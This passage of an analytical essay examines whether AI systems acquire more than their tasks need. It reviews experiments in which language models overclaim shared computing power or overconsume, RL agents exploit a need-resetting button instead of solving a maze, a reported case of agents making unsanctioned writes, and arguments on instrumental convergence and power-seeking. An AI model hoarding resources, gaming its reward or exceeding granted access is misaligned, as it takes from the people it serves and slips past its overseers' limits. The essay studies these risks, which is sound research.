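Copying can also make a model take too little. In one harvesting run, GPT-4o mini eventually repeated a cycle of taking 2, 3 and then 4 potatoes. It could have taken 4 every time, because the stock was at its limit of 20 and returned to 20 even after a harvest of 4. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested greedily in this simulation, but it kept some restraint and never used up the stock.

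In the stockpile simulation, the model can harvest 10 units a step and divide them between two stockpiles. The more a stockpile contains, the less reward each new unit earns. One GPT-4o mini run included a hint that balancing the stockpiles was beneficial. The model first split the units 5 and 5, then 4 and 6, and so on until it reached 0 and 10 at step 6. It kept that split to the end and finished with 125 units in one stockpile and 1,105 in the other. If the reward for each new unit were inversely proportional to the stockpile's size, a unit added to the smaller stockpile at that point would have earned almost nine times as much as one added to the larger.

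Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest that this neglect may arise because developers train models on a simple sum of several rewards. In a simple sum, 10 units of one thing are worth as much as 5 units of each of two things, so the model has no reason to balance them. If the value of each thing grew with its square root, 10 units of one would be worth about 3.2, while 5 units of each would be worth about 4.5 together. Training on a simple sum might explain why a model ignores a stockpile, but it doesn't explain the overeating well, because each extra unit of B made the reward worse however the model added the rewards up.

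Researchers could test the copying explanation by deleting the record of earlier steps partway through a run. The model can do the task without this record. If a model whose level B was 300 too high then stopped eating for B, copying its earlier answers had probably caused the excess. Researchers could also start a new run with an invented record of steadily growing meals and see whether the model kept increasing them.

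Unlike the rats in the devaluation test, the language models received feedback during the task. Their reward got worse after each excessive meal and they carried on, so ignorance is a less convincing explanation. But if they were copying their own recent answers rather than responding to the food, their behaviour was closer to a habit than to a drive to acquire.

These results come from two small models that are now old. The paper's 2026 revision reports the same two, so it provides no evidence about how 2026 models would perform. A newer model might keep to both targets for 100 steps, or it might start to drift later in a longer run.

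### Asking for more than one needs

A model might also take too much because it expects others to compete for the same supply. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) put four agents in charge of four tasks that shared 100 units of computing power. Each agent could see what every task needed and how valuable it was, then made one request. If the requests totaled more than 100 units, each agent received a share in proportion to its request.

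This rule can reward exaggeration. Suppose the agents need 25, 30, 35 and 40 units, or 130 in total. If they all ask for what they need, the first receives 100 × 25/130 = 19.2 units. If it asks for 35 and the others don't change their requests, the total rises to 140 and it receives 100 × 35/140 = 25 units, exactly what it needs even though it requested more. An agent that overclaims for this reason is acting strategically, and it should stop overclaiming when there is plenty for everyone.

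Abdullah X limited each agent to 30 units and varied what the agents knew about the limit. One group wasn't told the number, a second was told it, and a third was told it and instructed to treat it as a ceiling and request only what the task needed. The limit worked the same way in all three conditions. The table shows in how many decisions agents requested exactly 30 units when they needed less.

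| What the agent knew | Told to serve its own side | Told to serve everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Limit hidden | 0 of 256 | 2 of 256 |
| Limit visible | 7 of 256 | 16 of 256 |
| Limit visible, with the instruction | 0 of 256 | 0 of 256 |

Seeing the 30-unit limit made some agents ask for the full amount. They may have treated 30 as a suggestion, much as people's estimates move towards a number they have just seen. Even in the condition where this was most common, only about 6% of decisions were requests for exactly 30. That count leaves out excessive requests below the limit, such as asking for 25 units when the agent needed 15.

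The table shows that slightly fewer of the agents serving their own side asked for 30, although they should have overclaimed most if strategy explained the excess. The difference was much clearer in one model, GPT-4.1 Mini. With no limit, it didn't overclaim at all when it served its own side, but when it served everyone, its average overclaiming score rose to 0.64 and allocation efficiency fell from 0.997 to 0.825.

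The model's written reasoning suggests why. Some agents decided that the aim of serving everyone justified asking for enough to meet the whole group's demand. Suppose four agents share 100 units, and three need 10 each while the fourth needs 50. Honest requests add up to 80, so everyone gets enough. But if each agent asks for 80, each receives 25, which leaves the fourth 25 short while the other three hold a total of 45 units they can't use.

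The measure of this overclaiming fell to 0.02 with a hidden limit, 0.07 with a visible one and 0.04 when agents paid more to use a crowded supply. Adding the instruction to request only what the task needed reduced it to zero. Abdullah X found the pattern in GPT-4.1 Mini only after the main analysis and treats it as a hypothesis to test in a new experiment.

GPT-4.1 Mini seems to have overclaimed because it misunderstood what serving everyone required, rather than because it had a selfish strategy or a drive to acquire computing power. Such a drive should also have appeared when the model served its own side, and one sentence probably wouldn't have removed it. However, each agent made only one request, so the experiment couldn't show whether an agent that already had enough would ask again.

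### Agents with real access

Some agents can now take real resources. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites OpenAI's report on unsanctioned writes in May 2026 to Artifactory, a system for storing software packages, and Anthropic's assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents.

Evidence that an agent takes more than its task needs would have to show that it kept acquiring permissions, money or computing power after the task had no further use for them. Unauthorised access alone doesn't show this, because the agent might need it to finish the task. The agent might also take access because access helps with almost any goal, as the idea of instrumental convergence suggests.

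### A reward for meeting needs

Rather than telling a system when to stop, a designer can try to build the limit into its reward. One way to do this comes from a theory of how animals learn. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from homeostasis, the process that keeps temperature, blood sugar and other internal conditions near a set point. They measure an animal's unmet need by how far its internal state is from that point. The reward for an outcome is the fall in unmet need that it produces. (They call the unmet need a "drive", but it is a quantity that rises and falls, not a lasting tendency.)

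Suppose unmet need is the square of the distance from the set point, and reward is the reduction in unmet need. If an animal is 5 units short of food, eating 1 unit reduces its unmet need from 25 to 16, for a reward of 9. If it is only 2 units short, the same meal reduces unmet need from 4 to 1, for a reward of 3. If it is already at the set point, the meal raises unmet need from 0 to 1, for a reward of −1. Food is therefore worth more to a hungrier animal, and the penalty for eating past the set point gives the animal a reason to stop.

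The theory also covers needs that haven't arisen yet. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days, the fall in temperature gradually disappeared because the animals learned to counteract it when the cue appeared. When the cue came without the ethanol, their temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent rewarded only for reducing unmet need learned the same response, and its temperature also overshot when the cue appeared alone.

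A reward based on unmet need also has a fixed maximum. Write D₀ for the unmet need at the start, D₁ for the unmet need after one step, and so on up to D_T at the end. The rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T.

Every middle term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. Unmet need can't be negative, so the total can't exceed D₀. For example, if unmet need falls from 10 to 6, rises to 9 and then falls to 2, the rewards are 4, −3 and 7. They add up to 8, or 10 − 2, so the agent gains nothing by making itself hungry to eat again.

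The cancelling has a drawback. An agent that nearly starves and then recovers gets the same total as one that stays comfortable throughout, provided they start and finish in the same state. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that an agent must discount later rewards, because it will then reduce its unmet need as soon as it can. Discounting doesn't raise the maximum. If each reward counts γ times as much as the one before it, with γ below 1, the total becomes

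D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γᵀ⁻²D_T₋₁) − γᵀ⁻¹D_T.

Everything after D₀ is subtracted, and none of it can be negative.

### An agent that can reset its own needs

The maximum seems to make this kind of reward safe, since an agent can gain only so much by exploiting it. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether it does. Agents had 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small maze. Reaching the goal quickly earned close to 1 point. The agents also had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open or close doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew slowly. Unmet need was the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. This was also the most an agent could earn from relief in one episode.

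Metoyer then gave some agents an action that reset all three needs to zero, like a button that turns off hunger without providing any food. Agents learned to solve the maze in 2 of 80 training runs with this action and in 71 of 80 without it. In a second maze, none of the 20 runs with the action succeeded, while all 20 without it did.

Solving the maze would have earned more reward. Suppose an agent presses the button once and then takes 17 steps to the goal, while each need grows by 1/160 per step. The press earns 0.75. By the end, each need has grown back to at most 17/160, which subtracts about 0.03. Reaching the goal at step 18 adds 1 − 0.9 × 18/640 ≈ 0.97, for a total of about 1.69. An agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75.

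Metoyer checked this on 200 layouts of each maze and found that every layout had a route to the goal with a reward above 0.75. With the button available, the best routes used it once or twice and earned at least 1.46, even with later rewards discounted. Metoyer ran these checks after the experiments, and they assume that the agent can see the whole maze, although the real agents saw only a small area in front of them.

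The agents chose among their seven actions almost at random, which doesn't support the conclusion that they had become attached to the button. An agent choosing completely at random would press the button on about 14% of steps. When needs grew slowly, the agents pressed it on 6% or 10% of steps, depending on a training setting, and when needs grew faster they pressed it on 19% or 27%. They picked up the key in most episodes but seldom opened the door. Metoyer considers it safer to say that they failed to learn the task than that they learned to press the button.

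Metoyer suggests, but has not tested, that an agent acting at random presses the button about 91 times in a full episode, which keeps its needs low and earns nearly all the available relief. It rarely reaches the goal by chance, so training gives it only a weak signal that the goal is worth finding. The reward had a stopping point, and the agents stayed close to it without doing anything useful.

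In one set of runs, agents rewarded only for reaching the goal solved the maze 11 times out of 20. Adding the needs without the button raised this to 20 out of 20, so the need signal itself wasn't the problem. Adding the needs with the button lowered it to 1 out of 20.

### Charging for each press

Metoyer also penalized the agents for each button press. This penalty is an external stopping signal, like the effort of carrying another pellet.

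| Cost of each press | Runs that solved the maze | Share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

An agent acting at random presses the button 91 times. With a penalty of 0.1 per press, it would lose 9.1 points, far more than the 0.75 it could gain from relief. With a penalty of 0.01, it would lose 0.91, only slightly more than the possible gain. The smaller penalty reduced pressing to about 27 times an episode, for a total loss of 0.27, but most agents still failed to solve the maze. Agents with the larger penalty did learn to solve it, but more slowly than agents without a button.

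Metoyer had predicted that agents would keep pressing despite a penalty of 0.1 and that only 3 of 20 runs would succeed. This was one of 23 hypotheses he recorded before the relevant experiments, and the results did not support nine of them. He had also expected that at least 20% of the agents that found the goal and later failed would have partly learned the task before losing it, but only 7 of 77 had. The button mostly prevented agents from learning the task rather than replacing what they had already learned.

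Other failed predictions concerned agents that had no button and repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again. Each pick-up relieved one need, while the needs for new views and open doors stayed high. This behaviour appeared in none of 20 runs when needs grew by 1/160 a step, but in 18 of 20 when they grew by 1/30. It resembles hoarding in rats if, as has been claimed, they hoard for the activity rather than the store. However, it earned the agents less than solving the maze would have, and when needs grew fastest they lost more than a point an episode to unmet needs.

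Metoyer had thought the agents fell into this routine before they found the goal. If so, starting them near the goal early in training should have prevented it, but 10 of 20 agents still did it, compared with 9 of 20 without the help. Rescaling the learning signals mattered much more. Many training programs adjust each batch of these signals to a standard size, which can make small rewards as influential as large ones. With rescaling on, 27 of 60 agents kept picking up the key, compared with none of 60 when it was off, and a later experiment confirmed the difference. In the second maze, agents picked up the key repeatedly early in training but almost always stopped, although Metoyer had predicted that the behaviour would last.

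Metoyer uses hunger only as an inspiration and writes that the paper "makes no claim about evolved or learned rewards". He chose the three needs and the formula for relieving them, so the agents didn't learn these rewards in training. If an agent learns to collect keys during training, that tendency may have no set point or maximum. He speculates that a similar problem could arise if developers trained language models partly on the models' own assessments of their work, but he didn't test this.

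## The argument from animals to AI, premise by premise

Whether the tendencies that agents learn in training have any limit is part of a broader argument, which runs from foxes and hamsters to AI systems:

1. Some animal drives continue past need when a new environment removes what used to stop them.
2. Training gives AI systems acquisitive tendencies of a similar kind.
3. Deployment removes limits that held in training.
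4. Nothing else supplies the missing stop.

So AI systems will acquire more than their tasks need.

The conclusion is too strong for these premises. If training produces some tendencies like the fox's, and deployment removes some limits, then some systems will take too much in some situations. That would still matter, because developers can run thousands of copies of one system. But we can't learn from animals how often it would happen.

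The argument also depends less on the animals than their place at the top of the list suggests. If the three premises about AI were true, AI systems would take too much even if no fox ever killed more hens than it could eat. The animals serve as a working example of the mechanism.

### Premise 1: animal drives outlast their limits

The best evidence that animals acquire more than they need comes from foxes killing penned or defenceless prey, and from *Agelenopsis* spiders from sites where prey is scarce, which left many of their captures uneaten. But much apparent excess depended on need. Rats hoarded less when they always had food beside them, and the hamsters that still had pellets in April had roughly the reserve a cautious animal should keep. Nobody has given foxes a devaluation test, which would check whether they keep killing once the food is worth less to them.

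An animal that wastes much of what it stores may still need to store that much. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction, discuss squirrels in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They cite a few studies in which squirrels lost more than 70% of the nuts they hid, apparently because they forgot where the nuts were. But a squirrel that will lose 70% of its nuts has to hide 300 to have 90 in winter, so the losses are evidence of poor memory rather than of excessive hoarding.

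The premise is only about some drives, so a few good cases are enough to show that it's true. The foxes and spiders probably qualify, but they don't show what share of drives behave this way.

### Premise 2: training produces similar tendencies

The usual reason for expecting AI systems to resemble animals here is that evolution and training both shape an agent from outside, by repeatedly favouring changes that improve a score. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) uses evolution to explain how an agent can end up with a goal that differs from the score. Evolution favours organisms that pass on their genes, but people plan towards goals of their own and may decide not to have children.

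They also give the example of an AI agent that earns a reward for reaching doors, all of which are red in training. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it might go to the doors or to the red objects, because pursuing either goal would have earned the same reward in training.

Hubinger and colleagues mainly discuss agents that plan towards a single goal. The argument about acquisition depends on agents more like the squirrel that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Squirrels with a slight tendency to hide nuts survived more winters. A squirrel could in principle hide nuts as part of a plan to have descendants, but it would need a brain that understood winter, hunger and mating. A bare tendency to hide nuts was far easier for evolution to produce.

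Yudkowsky and Soares think the same holds for gradient descent, which trains neural networks by adjusting their parameters in small steps to improve a score. It strengthens whatever most easily improves behaviour, which may be an unwanted drive. Their example from today's AI is chatbots that flatter their users, even users at risk of psychosis.

Flattery is good evidence that training can produce tendencies nobody wanted. It is weaker evidence for this premise, because training often rewarded flattery directly and flattery doesn't involve acquiring anything. The game agents that collected keys and shields are a more relevant example.

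#### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope, one of the originators of shard theory, thinks evolution is a bad guide to AI. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) mainly disputes the claim that AI abilities will jump suddenly, but part of the essay bears directly on mismatch. Pope argues that each person's brain learns afresh from its own surroundings. He therefore describes ancestral and modern humans as different "training runs", rather than as the same people trained on the savannah and then released into a city. On his view, a modern taste for ice cream comes from new training, not from an old system meeting new conditions.

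This objection is stronger for people than for spiders. Maupin and Riechert's crossbreeding experiments showed that spiders inherit differences in superfluous killing. If an animal inherits a tendency that needs little learning, its ancestors' history resembles training, and its own life resembles the use of a trained model.

Pope also objects that evolution has very little control over what a brain learns. He estimates that a brain making two updates a second would make about 1.2 billion in 20 years. Evolution doesn't intervene in any of these updates. It acts only through who leaves descendants, and the next generation has to start learning again. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the network that produces the behaviour. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope adds that evolution couldn't select against a desire for ice cream when there was no ice cream,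 whereas developers can penalise a model for behaviour they don't want.

#### Genomes and parameters

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this difference is important. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another supplement to their book, they point out that the human genome has about 3 billion bases, or 750 megabytes of information, much of it repetitive. Evolution had to build every feature of the brain by changing a few genes at a time, whereas gradient descent calculates, for every batch of text, how a small change in each of billions of parameters would have affected the result.

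They conclude from this that gradient descent may produce only the appearance of friendship. Genes for being a good friend were a compact way to produce people who looked like good friends, but a model trained by gradient descent can store huge numbers of conversational patterns, so training depends less on that shortcut.

For acquisition, though, the same difference gives some reason for optimism. "Hide nuts" takes less information than "hide nuts unless the store is full and the winter looks mild", but a network has room for the longer rule. In the earlier calculation, a stopping signal with a 1% false-alarm rate was worth having only if gluts occurred on at least one day in 51. If only the false-alarm rate changed, to one in 100,000, gluts on one day in 50,000 would be enough. A network that learned such a precise rule could therefore benefit from it even if gluts were very rare.

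A system with the capacity to represent a rule won't necessarily learn it. With ordinary training, Abdel Sadek and colleagues' agents learned to stop collecting keys only when about 10% of levels had a surplus. Training that never includes a surplus doesn't favour the longer rule, which includes when to stop, whatever the system's capacity.

#### What a developer can see and correct

Selective breeding may be a closer comparison to AI training than natural selection is. A dog breeder knows what she wants and can refuse to breed from a dog that bites. Unlike a breeder, developers can also put a model through thousands of artificial situations, choose training examples that target a particular fault, and partly examine the network's internal workings.

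However, a breeder can reject a dog for biting only if somebody sees it bite. Developers have the same problem with a tendency that appears only when a system has money, time and access that no test can safely give it. The more such a tendency shows up in small ways first, the less serious the problem is. For example, a system that will one day rent too many servers may well ask for too much memory in an ordinary test.

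Human learning within one lifetime might be a better comparison still. One respondent to the essay *The evolution argument sucks* favours it because brains and language models both start out partly random, learn by prediction and reward, and take in a lot of language. On that view, Stamm's rats are better evidence than wild squirrels, and those rats changed their hoarding when the food supply changed. The respondent thinks experiments on language models are more relevant than either comparison, which seems right.

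Someone can reject the comparison with evolution and still expect training to produce a bundle of drives. Pope's own shard theory describes people as having many learned tendencies, with no appeal to evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares describe Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, in a similar way. Because it has 126 layers and performs only about 500 steps in sequence for each token (a word or piece of a word), their "wild guess" is that it is mostly an enormous collection of fairly shallow patterns that overlap and interact. They thought the models of August 2025 were already less shallow. Both sides accept that training can produce many separate tendencies, but they disagree about how well developers can control which ones it produces.

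Hubinger and colleagues don't use evolution to settle that question. In a footnote they call it "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, a proof that such things can exist, but they don't expect it to survive close scrutiny. The analogy can support little more than that. The game agents are better evidence for this premise, although they are far simpler than current systems.

### Premise 3: deployment removes limits

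Training often limits what a system experiences in ways nobody intended. Shah and colleagues' shield agents trained on episodes of 25 steps, which were too short for them to learn much about how to act once the monsters were gone. A language model may train on tasks that end after an hour and then work on one for a week. If its parameters stay fixed after release, Pope's objection doesn't apply to it, because the same trained system meets new conditions.

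But deployment can also add limits. A henhouse stops the hens from escaping and adds no other limit on the predator, whereas a company that gives an AI agent an account can also give it a spending cap, restricted permissions and a supervisor. Whether the agent faces more or fewer limits than in training depends on who deploys it and how carefully.

The kind of limit matters too. Suppose an agent rents servers at £1 an hour. A cap of 20 servers stops it at 20 whatever motivates it, but the price stops it only if it responds to prices. If the company pays the bill and nothing in the agent's instructions or training connects that bill to its choices, the hundredth server is as easy to rent as the first. Metoyer's larger penalties for button presses worked, but his agents trained with those penalties in place. A charge introduced after training might have no effect.

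The premise therefore holds for only some limits. For any system, it would be more useful to list the limits that ended acquisition in training and check whether each still exists in the new environment.

### Premise 4: nothing else supplies the stop

This is the easiest premise to attack, because one reliable way to stop acquisition would refute it. Candidates include retraining, instructions, the system's own reasoning, and costs. Costs work under the conditions just described.

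Retraining works if somebody notices the problem and the damage is reversible. A little varied training helped the CoinRun agents, but the tree-chopping agent recovered only because a few trees eventually grew back. Pope argues that training a model to act a certain way in one situation mainly affects how it acts in similar situations. If so, penalising a system for renting too many servers should also reduce how much storage it acquires, but the penalty offers less assurance about how the system will act in situations that look quite different.

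The evidence on instructions is mixed. Adding one sentence to the instructions stopped the excessive requests that Abdullah X counted, but Pihlakas and Kuriakose's models sometimes overate enormously even though their instructions mentioned targets. The experiments used different tasks and models, so we can't compare them directly. However, Abdullah X's agents made only a single request, while the overeating developed over dozens of steps. Instructions may influence early decisions more than later ones.

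Reasoning about the task is the most interesting candidate, because foxes can't do it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that a simple game agent may learn to collect keys for their own sake, but he thinks this is much less likely in a system that has learned from text on nearly every area of human knowledge. He writes that any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring the chests would be a mistake. When he put the idea to GPT-4o, an older model, it replied that hoarding keys would be counterproductive because the points came from chests.

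A system can explain a mistake and still make it. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a model that can predict what drunk people will say without becoming drunk. Thorstad discussed hoarding keys with GPT-4o but didn't have it play the game, so the exchange doesn't show whether it would hoard them. A better test would have a language model play hundreds of levels with surplus keys, then compare its moves with its explanations.

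Still, I expect explanations to help somewhat. A system that writes out its reasoning before it acts has at least one chance to detect that it has enough, and its developers can read the reasoning.

Several imperfect stops may work much better than one if they fail separately. Suppose each of the four fails in one unfamiliar situation in ten. All four then fail together in one situation in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but in one in ten if the same situations defeat them all. The real rate is probably in between, because the developers' instructions and training examples are both likely to miss a situation that the developers didn't foresee.

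The premise is therefore false as written. A weaker version, that all the available stops will sometimes fail at the same time, is plausible and supports the conclusion that excess will occur occasionally.

### Whether novelty frees a drive or weakens it

Even if all four premises were true, a new environment could reduce acquisition, because it may change the cue that triggers a drive as well as the limit on it. Beavers plug holes in response to the sound of running water. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, studies found that beavers ignored visible leaks that people had silenced. The beavers still needed an intact dam, but the cue to repair it was gone. Rats in a strange cage also brought home far fewer pellets than usual.

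A drive can also shift to a new object. This seems to have happened in the agent that tried to reach the keys displayed in the corner of its screen. Hubinger and colleagues' door-seeking agent might likewise ignore every blue door and spend its time among red objects.

An example shows how these effects combine. Suppose a system meets 10 files in each training task, each file triggers copying 80% of the time, and the disk fills up after 5 copies. With unlimited disk space, it would copy 8 files on average. But if the files at a new company look unfamiliar and trigger copying only 30% of the time, it would copy 3, fewer than in training even without the limit. If it met 100 of these files instead of 10, it would copy 30. Removing the limit matters only if the cue still triggers copying and there are enough files to exceed the old limit.

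A new attraction can also have a limit. People now have soft drinks, for example, but most of those who like sweet things don't drink them all day.

The animal cases can't be used to estimate whether animals in new environments more often take too much or too little, because the cases were chosen for animals taking too much. Cases of animals taking too little are also easy to find. An unbiased estimate would need a list of drives drawn up before anyone knew their effects in the new environment.

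Testing, however, gives one reason to expect excess in the AI systems that people actually use. Developers will usually notice a system that gathers too little, because it fails its task, but one that gathers too much may still finish. Suppose that 80 of 100 faulty systems take too little and 20 take too much, and that testing catches 90% of the first group and 30% of the second. That leaves 8 systems that take too little and 14 that take too much. These numbers are invented, but the bias seems real, and it comes from testing rather than from drives. Tests that also measured how much a system took would reduce it.

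### A different argument: instrumental convergence

Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 gave another reason to expect AI systems to acquire things. Bostrom defined convergent instrumental values as those that would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and inferred that many intelligent agents would pursue them. Resources are a standard example, because an agent that wants to make paperclips and one that wants to calculate the digits of π could both use more computers.

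This argument assumes that the agent works out which means serve its ends, whether or not training ever rewarded it for gathering computers. The argument from animals instead assumes that past success strengthened a tendency to gather, and the agent doesn't need to plan.

#### Gallow's critique

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects to Bostrom's inference because something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values his time more than the money it might bring and would probably fail. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources, since that would only delay the milk.

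Gallow then asks what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. He finds that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its current desires, and give it more choices later. He doesn't find that it would generally lean towards acquiring resources. Keeping more choices open may also bring it more resources, but doesn't always.

Thorstad adds that agents usually have several goals. He says he could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Many people also seek some money or influence without seeking control over everyone, so an argument for catastrophe has to show that an agent would seek power, and how much.

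#### Tarsney's partial defence

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to state the true part of the idea precisely. He describes an agent's position by the set of probability distributions over final outcomes that the agent could bring about. In the simplest version, one position gives more power than another if its set includes everything in the other's set and something more. He proves that if we know nothing about the agent's preferences except that it isn't indifferent between all outcomes, it is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position.

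For example, suppose that one position lets an agent have tea or coffee, and another lets it have tea, coffee or juice. We don't know its tastes, so each drink has a one-in-three chance of being its favourite. If juice is its favourite, it takes the larger menu. Otherwise the menus are equally good, and it chooses at random. It therefore takes the larger menu with probability

1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3.

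If there is a tiny charge for the larger menu, agents that prefer tea or coffee take the smaller one, and the probability falls to at most 1/3. Gallow's point about costs therefore matters even for an agent that Tarsney's result covers.

Tarsney has a stronger result for resources that raise an agent's chance of getting whichever outcome it wants, as money might raise its chance of getting any drink. Any agent that cares about outcomes at all would choose more of such a resource, and would give up at least a little to get it. He admits that treating real money, energy or computing power this way involves "quite a bit of idealization".

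He also proves that no ranking of positions by power can predict every choice. In an example with four outcomes, one position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. A second position lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is content with three outcomes and hates the fourth can avoid the fourth entirely in the first position, but gets it at least 1/6 of the time in the second. An agent that cares about only one outcome can get it 1/3 of the time in the first position and 1/2 of the time in the second. The two agents would therefore choose different positions, so no single ranking predicts both choices.

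Tarsney concludes that convergence predicts most when an agent has a real chance of near-total power, because such power would serve almost any goal. It may predict little in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and uses up resources. Tarsney and Gallow disagree less than they first appear to, since both find some tendency to keep options open. For everyday acquisition, Gallow's milk example seems the better guide. A planner will collect what helps with its task while the benefit outweighs the drawbacks, keep a reserve if the future is uncertain, and then stop.

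### An experiment to separate plans from drives

A detached drive is one that continues whether or not the thing it pursues is useful. Researchers could distinguish it from planning only by varying an item's usefulness and its familiar cue separately, which the experiments with keys and shields did not do.

Suppose a simulated agent learns to repair machines with batteries from blue crates. Only repairs earn a reward, and batteries are always scarce. In a separate phase with no crates present, it learns that batteries have no use in one building, which has mains power. It also learns, by watching, that green crates contain the same batteries. Researchers then test copies of the agent without feedback. Each test has four repairs and 20 crates, with one battery in each crate. In the building without mains power, each repair needs one battery. The agent knows that it can't keep anything it collects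 after the test, so it has no reason to build a reserve.

| Test | Planner that wants repairs | Planner that wants batteries for their own sake | Detached drive set off by blue crates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries needed, blue crates | About 4 | 20 | Up to 20 |
| Mains power, blue crates | 0 | 20 | Up to 20 |
| Batteries needed, green crates | About 4 | 20 | Few or none |
| Mains power, green crates | 0 | 20 | Few or none |

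The blue crates under mains power are a devaluation test. The green crates then distinguish a drive from a plan to own batteries, since both would produce the same result with blue crates alone. The researchers would also have to check that the agent knew the batteries were useless, perhaps by offering it a choice between a battery and a working power cable.

Real agents might not match any one column exactly. If an agent took 12 batteries from blue crates when it needed them and 6 when it didn't, its tendency to take them would depend partly on need. Adding a small penalty for each battery taken would help measure how strong the rest of the tendency was.

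### What hoarding animals imply about convergence

Food hoarding in animals isn't evidence for instrumental convergence, even though many species with different diets store food. Instrumental convergence is a claim about what rational agents with different goals would choose. A hamster can store food without choosing to do so as a means to an end, and natural selection favored reproductive success in all these species. The fact that so many of them hoard shows that storing food often helps animals survive.

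The animals don't count against it either. If a fox that keeps killing hens it can't use isn't reasoning about a final goal, its killing isn't a planning mistake, and its behaviour isn't evidence of what a good planner would do.

The animal cases show that a drive detached from need can produce conduct similar to a planner's. If somebody finds an AI system with more servers than its task needs, the remedy depends on which of the two is responsible. A planner should give the servers up once they stop being useful or become too expensive. A system with a detached drive might keep acquiring servers despite both changes, and stop only when the cue that triggers the drive disappeared or a cap took effect.

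The two routes could also combine. Yudkowsky and Soares think it fairly likely that a superintelligence trained by gradient descent would first pass through a stage with many shallow drives and inherit goals from those drives. A system with a drive to collect batteries might then start planning how to get more, including from crates of any colour. In the experiment, it would move from the last column of the table to the one before it. Nobody knows how likely that change is, but it would make the drive harder to stop, because hiding the blue crates would no longer help.
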